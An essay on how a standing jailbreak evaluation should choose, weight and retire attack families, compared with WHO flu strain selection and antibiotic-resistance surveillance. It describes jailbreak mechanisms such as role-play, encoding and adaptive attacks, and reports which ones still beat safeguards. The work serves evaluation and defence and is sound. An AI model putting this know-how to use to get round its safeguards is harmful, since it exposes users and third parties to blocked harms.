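# Choosing which jailbreak attacks a standing safety evaluation should track

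## What a standing jailbreak evaluation measures and why its attack list ages

A jailbreak is an input written to make an AI model give help that its safeguards would normally block. Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with, say, a weapon or a fraud, and many also put filters around the model. A jailbreak keeps the harmful request but changes how it is presented, for example by placing it in a role-play or encoding it so that it no longer looks harmful. Jailbreaks that work by the same mechanism form an attack family.

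A standing evaluation tests successive models against a list of jailbreaks over months or years. Its scores should stay comparable from one model to the next and reflect current attacks. The organisation that runs it, the evaluator, has to settle the list before testing starts, while attackers keep changing their methods. Public-health agencies face a similar problem when they choose influenza vaccine strains and track antibiotic resistance.

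### One round of testing

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete round that MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, ran on eight models. The round began with seed prompts, which are harmful requests with no attack applied. From about 12,000 candidates, the team looked for requests that at least two of 12 trial models had answered unsafely but most had handled safely, so that an attack could still turn safe responses into unsafe ones. Two reviewers then picked 24 seeds for each of 11 kinds of harm, 264 in all.

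The team sent every seed to every model as it stood. It then applied the attacks to the same seeds and sent the results too. A judge, which is a program and usually a language model, labelled each reply as harmful or not. The attack success rate is the share of attacked prompts that draw a harmful reply:

attack success rate = harmful replies to attacked prompts ÷ all attacked prompts

The eight models gave harmful replies to 11.08% of the plain seeds and 18.65% of the attacked ones. Role-play and template attacks succeeded 35.7% of the time, while encoding attacks and several other categories succeeded between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. A different selection of attacks would therefore have produced a different overall rate for the same models.

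Buyers can use such scores to choose a model, developers to decide whether a model is ready for release, and regulators to check what a developer reports. Maple and colleagues argue that a benchmark for these purposes must state why it includes or excludes each attack, and what it does not cover.

The judge is a weak point in any round. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight existing judging methods on 330 replies that people had already labelled, leaving out plain refusals because those are easy to judge. Accuracy ranged from 29% to 81%. The MLCommons judge, checked against human labels, passed 16.4% of harmful replies as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe replies as harmful. Those error rates cannot hold for the whole round, because a judge that flagged 37.9% of all safe replies would have reported a success rate of at least 37.9%, about twice what the round found. An evaluator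 therefore cannot correct the score by simply subtracting the error. The judge may also change between rounds, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that evidence of a judge's accuracy does not carry over when the evaluator replaces its underlying language model.

### The quantity behind the score

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of the probability of success under a stated threat model. The threat model specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals attackers pursue, and the conditions they work under. Two rates can be compared only if the quantities they estimate are comparable. The paper draws an analogy to medical trials, where a two-year survival rate for one treatment that is higher than the three-year rate for another doesn't show that the first treatment is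 better.

For a standing evaluation, the threat model that matters is what real attackers are doing in the period at hand. The target can then take this form:

R_t(m) = Σ_f w_t(f) · s_t(f, m)

Here m is the model, t is a period such as a quarter, and the sum runs over every attack family f. The weight w_t(f) reflects how much family f counts in real attacks during the period, and the weights add up to one. The term s_t(f, m) is how often family f succeeds against model m. The simplest weight is prevalence, the family's share of real attack attempts, which makes R_t(m) the chance that an attempt picked at random from the period succeeds. An evaluator who cares more about some harms than others can adjust the weights accordingly.

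Nobody observes R_t(m) directly. The evaluator can measure success rates for the families on the list, but usually has only rough evidence about the weights. A plain average over ten attacks still assigns weights, one tenth to each attack on the list and zero to every other attack, which is a strong assumption about what attackers do.

### How an old list goes wrong

The numbers in this table are invented, as an illustration. They describe one model, which its developer keeps updating, in two successive springs.

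| Attack family | Share of attempts, first spring | Success rate, first spring | Share of attempts, second spring | Success rate, second spring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 70% | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Encoding | 30% | 20% | 30% | 5% |
| New family | 0% | not in use | 50% | 40% |

In the first spring, R_t(m) is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20%, or 13%, and an evaluator who tests both families and weights them correctly gets that figure. A year later, the same list with the same weights gives 2.9%, which makes the model appear more than four times as safe, but the true figure has risen to 21.9%. Three separate changes produced the gap, and there is some evidence for each of them outside this example.

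**The mix of attacks changes.** *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow et al., 2025) collected 3,900 dated jailbreaks from February to December 2023 and found that different prompts dominated at different times. A detector, a program that flags jailbreaks, was trained on the first month alone. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. This is good evidence that the popularity of different jailbreaks shifted, but weaker evidence of how common each one was, because 3,000 of the prompts came from a simulation. The simulation assumed that users pick jailbreaks by their votes on a sharing site, or by how fast those votes are rising. The drift was slow enough that a detector retrained every week on its own labels kept up with it. The study can't show whether drift is still that gradual, because its data stop in 2023 and exclude multi-turn conversations and software-generated attacks.

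**Success rates fall as developers train against known attacks.** In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated a set of attacks every two weeks on two OpenAI models. When OpenAI switched GPT-3.5 to a new version in February, success rates fell for all but one attack, and the handwritten attacks nearly stopped working. Rates barely changed on GPT-4, which stayed on one version. Their judge is the one that scored 29% in the comparison by Huang and colleagues, who ran it on a smaller language model, so the absolute rates deserve little trust. The sudden drop is more credible because the judge stayed the same. Huang and colleagues also tested 11 attacks on 12 models and found that success generally fell with newer releases.

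The fall is real, and developers deserve credit for it, but it does not show that R_t(m) fell. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ran 30 published attacks on ten models under identical conditions. Against GPT-5.1, two attacks from late 2023 never succeeded, while one from October 2025 succeeded 94% of the time. A list frozen at the end of 2023 could have made that model look nearly invulnerable. Age is only a rough guide, though, since an attack from June 2025 also never succeeded against GPT-5.1, and one from October 2024 succeeded 78% of the time.

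A newer model is not always more robust than the last. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that static attacks, which are fixed in advance, almost never worked on the two models in its title. Adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises based on the model's replies, still worked. Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models tested, was the least robust on the two attack families that all three faced, with 8.19% of attempts succeeding, compared with 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 2.72% for Fable 5. An evaluator using only static attacks would have missed most of these weaknesses.

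**New families appear.** A family missing from the list contributes nothing to the score, however common or effective it is. In their conference slides, Fang and colleagues call the result a "growing coverage gap", because papers and code keep arriving after the benchmark's cutoff date. They count 258 jailbreak papers from 2022 to 2024 and more than 200 catalogued attacks. The figure of 258 comes from *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which found 12 papers presenting jailbreak benchmarks and 246 other jailbreak papers from November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, to November 2024. The 246 came from four curated reading lists, so the true total is probably higher.

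Evaluations cover a small share of the published attacks. MLCommons implemented 12 and Fang and colleagues implemented 30. This may not be a failing, since many published attacks are variations on one mechanism, and publication is poor evidence that an attack is in use. Piet and colleagues left out attacks that rely on automated optimisation, partly because they are costly and less common among real users. The number of papers shows how much an evaluator has to sift through, but not which weights in the formula have changed.

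### From a new attack to a score in use

The lag is the time between an attack coming into use and a score that reflects it. It builds up in steps.

An evaluator notices a new attack only once it surfaces somewhere the evaluator is looking, such as a forum, a paper or a company's records of misuse. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak private can indefinitely extend the delay between its first use and its discovery.

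Next, someone has to reproduce the attack as working code. According to Fang and colleagues, evaluators who do this by hand add attacks weeks or months after publication. Their system, in which AI agents read the paper and write the code, took an average of 28.2 minutes per attack. The copies' success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, although individual attacks ranged from 16 points below to 20 points above. On five attacks tried both ways, copies succeeded 66.5% of the time when made from the paper alone and 86.3% when the agents also had the original code. The system needs a paper to start from, which a jailbreak passed around on a forum doesn't have.

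Adding an attack to the list takes longer than copying it, because the rest of the test has to work with it. Maple and colleagues report that they added two attacks to the benchmark after freezing the set of human-labelled replies used to calibrate the judge, so the set held no examples of either. They dropped another attack from the results because the judge could not handle it properly, which left a category without a score.

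Then the evaluator publishes the results. MLCommons gave developers 14 days' notice and circulated preliminary results before release. People then use the score until a newer one replaces it, and this stage may be the longest.

Suppose an attack comes into use in January. The evaluator notices it in March, has working code by May, includes it in the round that starts in July, and publishes the score in October, nine months after the attack came into use. A buyer who consults the score the following September is relying on a list that closed 14 months earlier. Cutting the reproduction step from two months to half an hour would give the evaluator working code in March, but the score would still come out in October because the attack would have to wait for the July round. Faster reproduction helps only if the evaluator also runs rounds more often or adds attacks between rounds.

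Computer security has an older example of tests staying in use after their attacks are out of date. Researchers test intrusion-detection systems, which watch a network for signs of a break-in, on recorded traffic. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that some of these datasets stayed in widespread use for over a decade, although they were obsolete within two years of release. A familiar dataset remains convenient because researchers can compare a new result with all the earlier ones, however old its attacks are.

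Replacing the list also makes results harder to compare over time. MLCommons reported a gap between plain and attacked prompts of 19.8 percentage points in an earlier version of its benchmark and 7.57 points in the 2026 round. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the drop as direct evidence of safer models, because the models, seeds, attacks and judge had all changed.

An evaluator therefore has four decisions to make each round. The first is where to look for attacks in real use and which of them to test. The second is how to weight them, since an equal weighting is also a guess about w_t(f). The third is when to retire an attack. Abdelnabi and colleagues propose updating the list like the basket behind a consumer price index, but an evaluator could use another rule. The fourth is how to check the resulting score against what real attackers achieve.

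## How influenza vaccine strains are chosen months ahead

Health agencies must choose which influenza viruses a vaccine will target before they know which will be spreading when people receive it. The World Health Organization (WHO) makes this choice twice a year, in February for the next northern winter and in September for the next southern one. The few strains it picks represent all the viruses of the coming season, much as the attacks on an evaluator's list represent all the attacks in use.

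### From patient samples to a recommendation

The evidence comes from the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System, a network of 165 institutions. Its laboratories collect and test 10 to 12 million samples a year, according to WHO's *Post-presser links* (2026). National Influenza Centres pass specimens, viruses and data to a smaller group of WHO Collaborating Centres, which sequence the viruses' genes. These centres also test how well existing antibodies, the blood proteins that can recognise and block a virus, work against each new one.

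Experts from the network then meet for about four days. They review the genetic and antibody results, influenza activity around the world, and tests on blood from vaccinated people (WHO, 2026). They also receive forecasts of which strains will spread and confidential estimates of how well the current vaccine is working, according to WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026).

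WHO only recommends strains. National or regional authorities approve the final vaccine composition, and most follow its recommendation. Manufacturers need at least six months to have doses ready, according to *WHO updates all 3 viral strains*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. *A new high-throughput method for flu vaccine strain selection*, from the Seattle research centre Fred Hutch, gives a timeline for the southern hemisphere. Laboratories take about two months to isolate viruses and three to characterise them. Manufacture and licensing then take nearly four months, packaging and distribution two, and vaccination half a month. Including the meeting, it takes about a year to go from isolating viruses to vaccinating people.

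### Genetic change and antigenic change

Most of this work concerns haemagglutinin, the surface protein that antibodies mainly target. Two influenza A subtypes, H3N2 and H1N1, circulate every year. Haemagglutinin gains three or four amino-acid changes a year in H3N2 and two or three in H1N1, according to Kikawa, Huddleston and colleagues (2026), in *Near real-time data on the human neutralizing antibody landscape to influenza virus*. Genetic distance is a count of such changes.

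Antigenic distance is how differently antibodies respond to two strains, and it does not simply follow the number of genetic changes between them. A Finnish study, *Reduced neutralising antibody responses against emerging 2025/26 influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 subclade D.3.1*, cites earlier work that traced the major antigenic changes in H3N2 to just seven positions in the protein. New antigenic clusters, groups of strains that antibodies treat much alike, appear about every 3.3 years. A virus can therefore change genetically for some time with little effect on immunity, then escape much of that immunity through a few changes at key positions.

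Laboratories usually measure antigenic distance with serum, the part of blood that contains antibodies, from a ferret infected with one known strain. They dilute the serum step by step and record its titre, the highest dilution that still stops a virus from binding to red blood cells. A titre of 320 means the serum still worked when diluted 320-fold. In WHO's February 2026 results, serum raised against the H3N2 strain chosen for 2025–26 egg-based vaccines had a titre of 320 against that strain, but 40 or lower against six recent viruses from a new group, subclade K. Serum raised against a K virus had titres of 320 to 1,280 against the same six.

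A Canadian surveillance study shows that a virus's place on the genetic family tree gives only a first guess at whether it matches the vaccine. Separovic, Sabaiduc and colleagues (2026), in *Interim 2025/26 influenza vaccine effectiveness estimates*, counted an eightfold drop in titre as a mismatch. Six viruses outside subclade K shared almost all its changes at the sites antibodies recognise, and none of the six matched the vaccine. Nearly all the sequenced H1N1 viruses belonged to newer subclades than the vaccine strain, yet 52 of the 53 tested still matched it. Jailbreaks raise the same problem, since two prompts can share few words and still exploit the same weakness.

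### Why a strain must also grow

Manufacturers still grow the viruses for many influenza vaccines in hens' eggs. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2024) point out in *MAIVeSS* that a production strain therefore needs a high yield as well as a good antigenic match. A perfect match that grows badly could leave manufacturers short of doses, so a slightly worse match that grows well may be chosen instead.

Growth in eggs can also change the virus. In early 2026, every available egg-grown sample from two newly rising groups of influenza B had acquired mutations that altered its haemagglutinin. Ferret serum raised against these samples recognised circulating viruses less well than serum raised against cell-grown viruses of the same kind. WHO therefore publishes two lists, one for egg-based vaccines and one for the rest. An evaluator who turns a published attack into working code has a similar problem, since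 some of the copies Fang and colleagues made were markedly weaker than the originals.

### How subclade K missed the vaccine

In February 2025, WHO chose the vaccine strains for the northern winter of 2025–26 (*Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines*). The H3N2 strain came from a group called J.2, a reasonable choice at the time. Subclade K, a descendant of J.2, still made up less than 1% of viruses on 2 July, according to *Influenza A/H3N2 epidemiology in England during the 2025 to 2026 season*. By 13 December, subclade K had reached 94% in Europe.

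Surveillance in the southern hemisphere showed a rapid rise in K in August, and Canadian researchers posted a warning about the new H3N2 mutations in October. By then manufacturers had made and distributed the northern vaccine.

The September 2025 meeting, which chose strains for the southern season of 2026, was a second chance to include K. Kirsebom, Thompson and colleagues (2025) report in *Early influenza virus characterisation and vaccine effectiveness in England in autumn 2025* that early results presented there suggested that serum raised against the northern vaccine strains reacted poorly to K. WHO's September *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2025) replaced the H3N2 strain with one from J.2.4, the group from which K descends. Danuta Skowronski, an influenza researcher at the British Columbia Centre for Disease Control, told CIDRAP that K had again appeared too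 recently to be included.

The J.2.4 strain was a closer match. Kirsebom and colleagues tested eight K viruses with serum raised against a similar strain, and the titres for four of them were within fourfold of the serum's titre against its own strain. The northern strains were a severe mismatch. Titres for all ten K viruses tested fell more than 32-fold with serum for the egg-grown strain and at least eightfold with serum for the cell-grown one.

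### What the mismatched vaccine achieved

Researchers measured protection by comparing patients who had similar symptoms. Doctors in the Canadian network took samples from people with acute respiratory illness, and laboratories tested them for influenza. If the vaccine works, vaccinated people should be rarer among those who test positive. The formula is:

vaccine effectiveness = (1 − odds ratio) × 100%

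Of 1,696 patients with H3N2, 303 had received the vaccine, compared with 739 of 2,752 patients without influenza. The odds ratio is (303 ÷ 1,393) ÷ (739 ÷ 2,013), or 0.59, which gives an effectiveness of 41%. After adjusting for other differences between the groups, Separovic and colleagues estimated effectiveness at 40% against H3N2 as a whole and 37% against K (95% confidence interval 20% to 50%). Yet none of the 79 K and K-like viruses they tested in the laboratory matched the vaccine.

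Other estimates varied, but most also showed useful protection:

- In England, Kirsebom and colleagues found that the vaccine cut emergency visits and hospital admissions for influenza by 72–75% in children and adolescents, and mostly by 32–39% in adults.
- *Influenza vaccine effectiveness from nine studies during drifted A(H3N2) subclade K predominance*, which covers 19 European countries, reports 25–45% across all ages against influenza A.
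- *Modest protection from vaccination against influenza A(H3N2) subclade K, Beijing, China* puts effectiveness at 23.5%.
- In Suzhou, in eastern China, *Northern Hemisphere 2025/26 influenza vaccine effectiveness* found that vaccination roughly halved outpatient visits for influenza but had no statistically significant effect on hospital admissions.

These figures aren't directly comparable, because England relies mainly on enhanced vaccines, over 90% of the Canadian doses were egg-based, and the English study ended on 2 November, before protection had time to fade. Still, the European and English results were in the normal range for recent seasons, and the Canadian figure was in the low middle of that network's range since 2012–13. Although WHO had missed the dominant strain, the loss of protection that many scientists feared did not occur.

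One likely reason is that the ferrets in these tests have met influenza only once, while most adults have met it many times. *What happened to the feared ‘subclade K’ flu strain?*, an article from the international vaccine organisation Gavi, describes a study of blood from 243 people. Most already had antibodies that could recognise K, and the 2025–26 vaccine strengthened the response. Kikawa and colleagues' results are less reassuring, because many of their human samples had lower titres against K than against other strains. The two findings are compatible, since a moderate drop in immunity could help a virus spread while leaving many people partly protected.

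The Canadian H1N1 result is another reason not to rely on laboratory matches. Nearly all the H1N1 viruses tested matched the vaccine, but its estimated effectiveness against them was 31%, lower than against the mismatched H3N2. The interval for H1N1, 3% to 50%, is too wide to show that the difference is real.

Nobody can say how much the mismatch reduced protection, because nobody received a vaccine containing K that winter. A matched vaccine might have done only slightly better than 37%, or much better.

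### The 2026 recommendations

In February 2026, WHO replaced all three strains in the Northern Hemisphere vaccine. The new H3N2 strain belongs to subclade K. WHO had already chosen the new H1N1 strain for the Southern Hemisphere vaccine in September 2025.

The influenza B change is the clearest example of WHO planning ahead. Influenza B was rare worldwide that winter, but two of its groups, C.3 and C.3.1, were making up a growing share of cases in East Asia and North America. Serum raised against the old vaccine strain reacted poorly with them. Serum raised against a C.3.1 virus from Pennsylvania reacted well with both groups and with the established ones, so WHO could extend cell-based vaccines to cover the growing groups without losing coverage of the others.

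CIDRAP's *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern hemisphere flu shots* reports that the September 2026 meeting recommended the same strains for the 2027 southern season. That season typically starts in April, so K will enter the southern vaccine about 20 months after it emerged. Messenger RNA vaccines could shorten manufacturing to six to eight weeks, CIDRAP notes, and might let companies respond to a late change. To get the full benefit, WHO would have to choose strains later or be ready to revise its choice between meetings.

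### Forecasting the match

A better forecast is another way to deal with the delay. Wenxian Shi, Regina Barzilay and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built VaxSeer, a machine-learning system that ranks candidate vaccine strains. They describe it in *Influenza vaccine strain selection with an AI-based evolutionary and antigenicity model* (2025).

VaxSeer makes two predictions. The first is dominance, the share of infections each strain will cause in the coming season. A model trained on haemagglutinin sequences estimates how fast each strain spreads, and the system then accounts for competition between strains. The second is antigenicity, the result that a candidate vaccine would get against each strain in the red-blood-cell test. The system combines the two into a coverage score:

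coverage(v) = Σ_i p_i · a(v, i)

Here v is the candidate vaccine strain, p_i is the predicted share of strain i, and a(v, i) is the predicted match between them. The score can't exceed zero, and a score closer to zero means a better match. In *MIT researchers develop AI tool to improve flu vaccine strain selection*, Gordon compares the score to the negative of a distance.

The numbers below are invented for illustration. Each step of −1 means the titre halves, so −4 is a 16-fold drop.

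| Circulating strain | Predicted share | Match with vaccine P | Match with vaccine Q | Match with vaccine R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 45% | 0 | −4 | −2 |
| Q | 35% | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| R | 20% | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| **Coverage score** | | **−1.8** | **−2.2** | **−1.6** |

R is the rarest strain but the best choice for the vaccine, because it is fairly close to both of the others. The most common strain would have given a worse average match.

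The researchers tested VaxSeer on ten past seasons, scoring its choices and WHO's against the strains that actually circulated, using real laboratory results. For H3N2, VaxSeer's choice scored better than WHO's in nine seasons. For H1N1, it scored as well or better in six. If each season were a coin toss, VaxSeer would win nine or more of the ten about 1% of the time, so the H3N2 result is hard to attribute to luck. The H1N1 result, with ties counted in VaxSeer's favour, is close to what chance would give.

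Such a test, called a backtest, has to keep later information out of the forecast. *VirPLM*, a paper on another prediction model, sets its cutoffs at 1 February and 1 September, around the time of the WHO meetings. It uses later viruses only to score the choices. Even with these cutoffs, researchers design their models knowing how influenza evolved in the years being tested.

A backtest also can't show that VaxSeer's vaccines would have prevented more illness, because nobody received them. Gordon explains that the team therefore used laboratory match instead. VaxSeer's predicted scores correlated strongly with the effectiveness of past vaccines, which gives this substitute some support. But in the 2025–26 season, vaccines with a very poor laboratory match still gave ordinary protection, so a better coverage score in a given season may mean little for patients.

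The comparison is also somewhat unfair to WHO, which has to choose strains that manufacturers can produce. VaxSeer does not account for manufacturing limits, people's immune history or any viral protein other than haemagglutinin. Replaying a past season also assumes that the same viruses would have spread if people had received a different vaccine. This assumption is plausible for influenza, where infection is thought to shape the population's immunity more than vaccination does. It is riskier for a public list of jailbreaks, because developers can train their models against the attacks on it.

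### Measuring human antibodies at scale

Researchers at Fred Hutch have tried to improve the evidence available at the meeting. They give each virus strain a genetic barcode, mix the strains and expose the mixture to a person's serum at several dilutions. They then sequence the barcodes to see which strains still infected cells. One experiment can measure a person's antibodies against more than a hundred strains.

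Before the September 2025 meeting, the group tested 188 human samples against 140 strains. Antibodies blocked most of the recent H3N2 viruses about as well as they blocked the vaccine strain, but they were much less effective against a few small groups of viruses. According to Fred Hutch, participants at the meeting used these data to justify updating a component of the Southern Hemisphere vaccine.

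For the February 2026 meeting, Kikawa and colleagues measured 302 samples against 91 strains. They included common strains, strains that seemed to be spreading quickly, and strains with mutations at sites known to affect antibodies. K viruses had the lowest titres of the H3N2 strains, and some K viruses with additional mutations had even lower titres, which could make them the next to spread. Kikawa, Loes and colleagues (2026) support this inference in *High-throughput neutralization measurements correlate strongly with evolutionary success of human influenza strains*, where they found that strains that escape human antibodies tend to spread well.

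The method is only slightly faster than the traditional one, taking about four and a half months instead of five, but it tests many more people and strains. This matters because an average can hide large differences. For example, children's antibodies weakened much more against the newest H3N2 groups than adults' did.

### What an evaluator can borrow

If an evaluator closes its list of attacks in July and people rely on the scores until the following autumn, the evaluator should likewise choose attacks for that later period. A rare attack that is spreading quickly may deserve a place ahead of a common one that is declining, as the rare but rising influenza B groups did.

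Evaluators can also choose representative jailbreak attacks much as vaccine planners choose representative strains. One attack can stand in for a cluster if its results predict those of the others, and the most common attack isn't always the best choice. An evaluator who has measured how closely the attacks' results agree can calculate how well each one covers the cluster.

WHO's network also develops candidate vaccine viruses in advance that may never be needed, including some for animal influenza that is not spreading between people. In February 2026, WHO recommended a new one for an avian strain. An evaluator could likewise keep working code and human-labelled replies ready for attacks that are still rare, which would have helped MLCommons with the two attacks it added late.

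Finally, someone has to check the match once the season is under way. The Canadian network compared the circulating viruses with the vaccine and separately measured whether vaccinated people got ill less often. Either result alone would have misled people about K. An evaluator can likewise check both whether the listed attacks resemble those in use and whether the score predicts what real attackers achieve.

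A flu vaccine has room for three strains, or four in older versions that still include a type of influenza B with no confirmed detection since March 2020, so adding one usually means dropping another. An evaluation, by contrast, can hold hundreds of attacks, so an evaluator facing a similar choice to the one between J.2.4 and K could test both. The harder decision would then be how much weight to give each.

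The other difference is that a vaccine protects people, while an evaluation only measures how vulnerable a model is. Even the mismatched 2025–26 vaccine prevented a good deal of illness, but an attack list that misses the year's main jailbreak gives no protection against it and may make a vulnerable model look safe. However, an evaluator can recover from a bad choice more easily than WHO can. As soon as the evaluator has working code for the missed attack, it can run the attack on the same models and correct the score.

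## How resistance surveillance samples infections and decides when to drop a drug

Agencies that track antibiotic resistance measure how often bacteria survive each drug now, whereas influenza experts choose vaccine strains for a season that hasn't started. The agencies use their results to decide which drugs doctors should stop relying on. A jailbreak evaluator similarly needs an estimate of how common each attack family is and a rule for dropping old attacks.

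### Infections, isolates and denominators

When a doctor suspects a bacterial infection, a laboratory can try to grow bacteria from the patient's blood, urine or another sample. Bacteria of one species grown from a sample are called an isolate. The laboratory exposes the isolate to several antibiotics and classes it as susceptible, intermediate or resistant to each one.

WHO collects these results from countries through its Global Antimicrobial Resistance and Use Surveillance System (GLASS). WHO's *GLASS manual for antimicrobial resistance surveillance in common bacteria causing human infection* (2023) defines two main measures, which have different denominators:

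resistant share = patients with a resistant isolate ÷ patients with an isolate tested against that drug

resistant infections per 100,000 = patients with a resistant isolate ÷ all patients sampled × 100,000

Suppose a hospital takes blood from 10,000 patients, finds the bacterium *E. coli* in 200 of them, and tests all 200 isolates against one antibiotic. If 80 resist it, the resistant share is 40% and the rate of resistant infections is 800 per 100,000 patients. Next year, better hygiene halves the susceptible infections from 120 to 60 but leaves the 80 resistant ones. The resistant share rises to 57%, although the rate is still 800. A doctor choosing a drug for a confirmed *E. coli* infection needs the share, while a health ministry needs the rate to know how many people are affected. The prevalence of an attack family is also a share, so it can rise simply because other attacks have declined.

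The denominator can also change from drug to drug. Some laboratories test a second-line antibiotic only on isolates that already resist the first-line one, which makes resistance to the second-line drug look more common than it is. Patients whose samples grew nothing appear only in the second measure, so a country that doesn't record negative results can't calculate it.

### What GLASS found

Twenty-five countries sent resistance data to GLASS for 2016, its first year of collection, and 104 did for 2023. Those 104 countries have over 70% of the world's population. WHO's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025) draws on more than 23 million laboratory-confirmed infections. It covers 93 combinations of bacterium, antibiotic and infection type, drawn from eight kinds of bacteria, 22 antibiotics and four types of infection.

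The report's headline is that about one in six confirmed infections in 2023 were resistant to antibiotics. The underlying figure, 17.2%, is the median across the 93 combinations, so it isn't a share of all infections. A median can obscure high resistance to individual drugs. Gonorrhoea's median resistance is about 0.8% because resistance to four of the six common drugs is below 1%, yet 75.0% of gonorrhoea infections resist ciprofloxacin and 12.6% resist azithromycin. Likewise, the average success rate over many jailbreaks can be low even if one of them nearly always works.

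Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose in 40% of the combinations of bacteria and antibiotics that WHO tracked over time, usually by a relative 5% to 15% a year. One of the fastest increases was in resistance to imipenem, an antibiotic for severe infections, in *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections. By 2023, 16.7% of bloodstream infections with this bacterium were resistant to imipenem.

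Coverage is still patchy. Only 7 of 35 countries in WHO's Region of the Americas reported data for 2023, and large parts of sub-Saharan Africa, Central Asia and Latin America reported little or nothing. Of the 104 countries that reported, 48 had all the core parts WHO recommends for a surveillance system, such as laboratory quality checks.

Countries that test less report more resistance. Across 95 countries, the correlation between the number of bloodstream infections tested per million people and median resistance was −0.74. WHO offers two explanations: resistance may really be higher where health systems are weak, and countries with few laboratories may test mainly the sickest patients in large hospitals. The correlation can't separate the two, because weak health systems and scarce testing tend to occur together. WHO adjusts its estimates for differences in coverage and population, but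 these adjustments depend on assumptions about infections that nobody tested.

### How selective testing inflates resistance

In another invented example, 1,000 patients have the same infection and get the same drug. Of these, 100 carry resistant bacteria. Treatment fails in 80% of the resistant infections and, for other reasons such as missed doses, in 5% of the susceptible ones.

| What the laboratory counts | Resistant isolates | All isolates | Resistant share |
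|---|---|---|---|
| One isolate from every patient | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| One isolate from each patient whose treatment failed | 80 | 125 | 64% |
| Every isolate, with three from each resistant patient and one from each of the others | 300 | 1,200 | 25% |

Testing only the failures makes resistance look more than six times as common as it is. An agency could work back from 64% to 10% if it knew both failure rates, but to learn them it would have to test some patients whose treatment succeeded.

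The trend is unreliable too. If true resistance doubled to 20%, the figure based on failures would rise only from 64% to 80%. If the clinic instead began testing every patient, its figure would drop from 64% to 10% with no change in the bacteria. WHO warns that rates may shift for similar reasons as countries add clinics and hospitals to their surveillance. A company that learns of jailbreaks mainly when they succeed will similarly misjudge what attackers try.

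Differences in who gets tested also distort the sample. Intensive-care patients are more likely to be tested than people with a simple urinary infection, and people who buy antibiotics at a pharmacy without seeing a doctor never enter the data. The GLASS manual points out that data from city hospitals may still describe those hospitals well, but that it is a mistake to base treatment in rural areas on them.

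### Better samples

The simplest correction is to count each patient once. Doctors often sample people with resistant infections repeatedly, so WHO asks countries to keep only the first isolate of each species from each type of sample per patient, generally over a year. This prevents one difficult case from counting many times, but it also discards resistance that develops during treatment, because countries drop later isolates even if the resistance pattern has changed. WHO therefore wants local sites to send every result to a national centre and let the centre remove the duplicates, so the full record still exists.

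Counting each patient only once doesn't correct for outbreaks, because if one resistant strain infects 30 people on a ward, all 30 still count. WHO recommends a full-year reporting period, which dilutes a short outbreak and evens out seasonal changes.

Neither correction accounts for patients whom doctors never tested, so WHO proposes periodic national surveys to include them. These surveys usually last no more than 12 months. The organisers randomly sample hospitals, including those without a laboratory, and test every consecutive patient who meets a fixed definition of the infection. Staff therefore can't favour the sickest patients or those whose treatment failed, but the surveys still miss people who never reach a hospital.

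The survey also has to be large enough. The usual formula for a simple random sample is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here n is the number of isolates needed, p is the expected resistant share, and d is the margin of error at 95% confidence. WHO advises planners to assume a share close to 50%, the value that requires the most isolates. With p at 0.5 and a margin of five percentage points, n is 385. Patients within a hospital tend to resemble one another, so a real survey needs more than 385 isolates. For bloodstream infections, WHO uses a planning figure of one in ten samples growing bacteria. At that rate, a survey must sample 3,850 patients to collect 385 isolates of any kind, and many more to collect 385 of a single species.

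Continuous testing on this scale is expensive, so some programmes use sentinel sites, a chosen group of clinics that follow the same protocol every year. A sentinel site can test every eligible patient, or a fixed number in the order they arrive, so staff don't choose whom to test. The United States tracks gonorrhoea this way, through the Gonococcal Isolate Surveillance Project. Sentinel data show trends well because the sites and methods stay the same, but they can miss resistance that begins elsewhere.

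### The 5% rule for gonorrhoea drugs

Gonorrhoea treatment depends heavily on surveillance. *Assessing thresholds of resistance prevalence* explains that doctors usually diagnose the infection with a test for the bacterium's genetic material, which doesn't routinely show which drugs will work. Doctors therefore prescribe whatever the national guideline recommends, and the people who write the guideline need to know when a drug is failing too often.

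According to *Projecting the development of antimicrobial resistance in Neisseria gonorrhoeae*, WHO recommends that a first-line treatment cure more than 95% of infections, and that a country change it once 5% or more of cases fail treatment or 5% or more of tested isolates are resistant. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has also recommended a change above 5% (*Cephalosporin Resistance in Neisseria gonorrhoeae*).

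Ethiopia made a change of this kind when it replaced ciprofloxacin with ceftriaxone. Its 2006 guideline had recommended ciprofloxacin because nobody had yet documented resistance to it there. *Antimicrobial susceptibility profile of Gonococcal isolates obtained from men*, a study from Addis Ababa, then found that 25 of 361 isolates were not fully susceptible to either ciprofloxacin or penicillin, so at least 6.9% were not fully susceptible to ciprofloxacin. Ethiopia changed the drug in response to this and other studies.

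China kept recommending ciprofloxacin for much longer. *Twenty-five-year changing pattern of gonococcal antimicrobial susceptibility in Shanghai* reports that resistance was already 15%, three times WHO's limit, when China began recommending the drug in 1993. Surveillance showed resistance passing 80% in 1997, but the drug stayed in the guideline until 2007.

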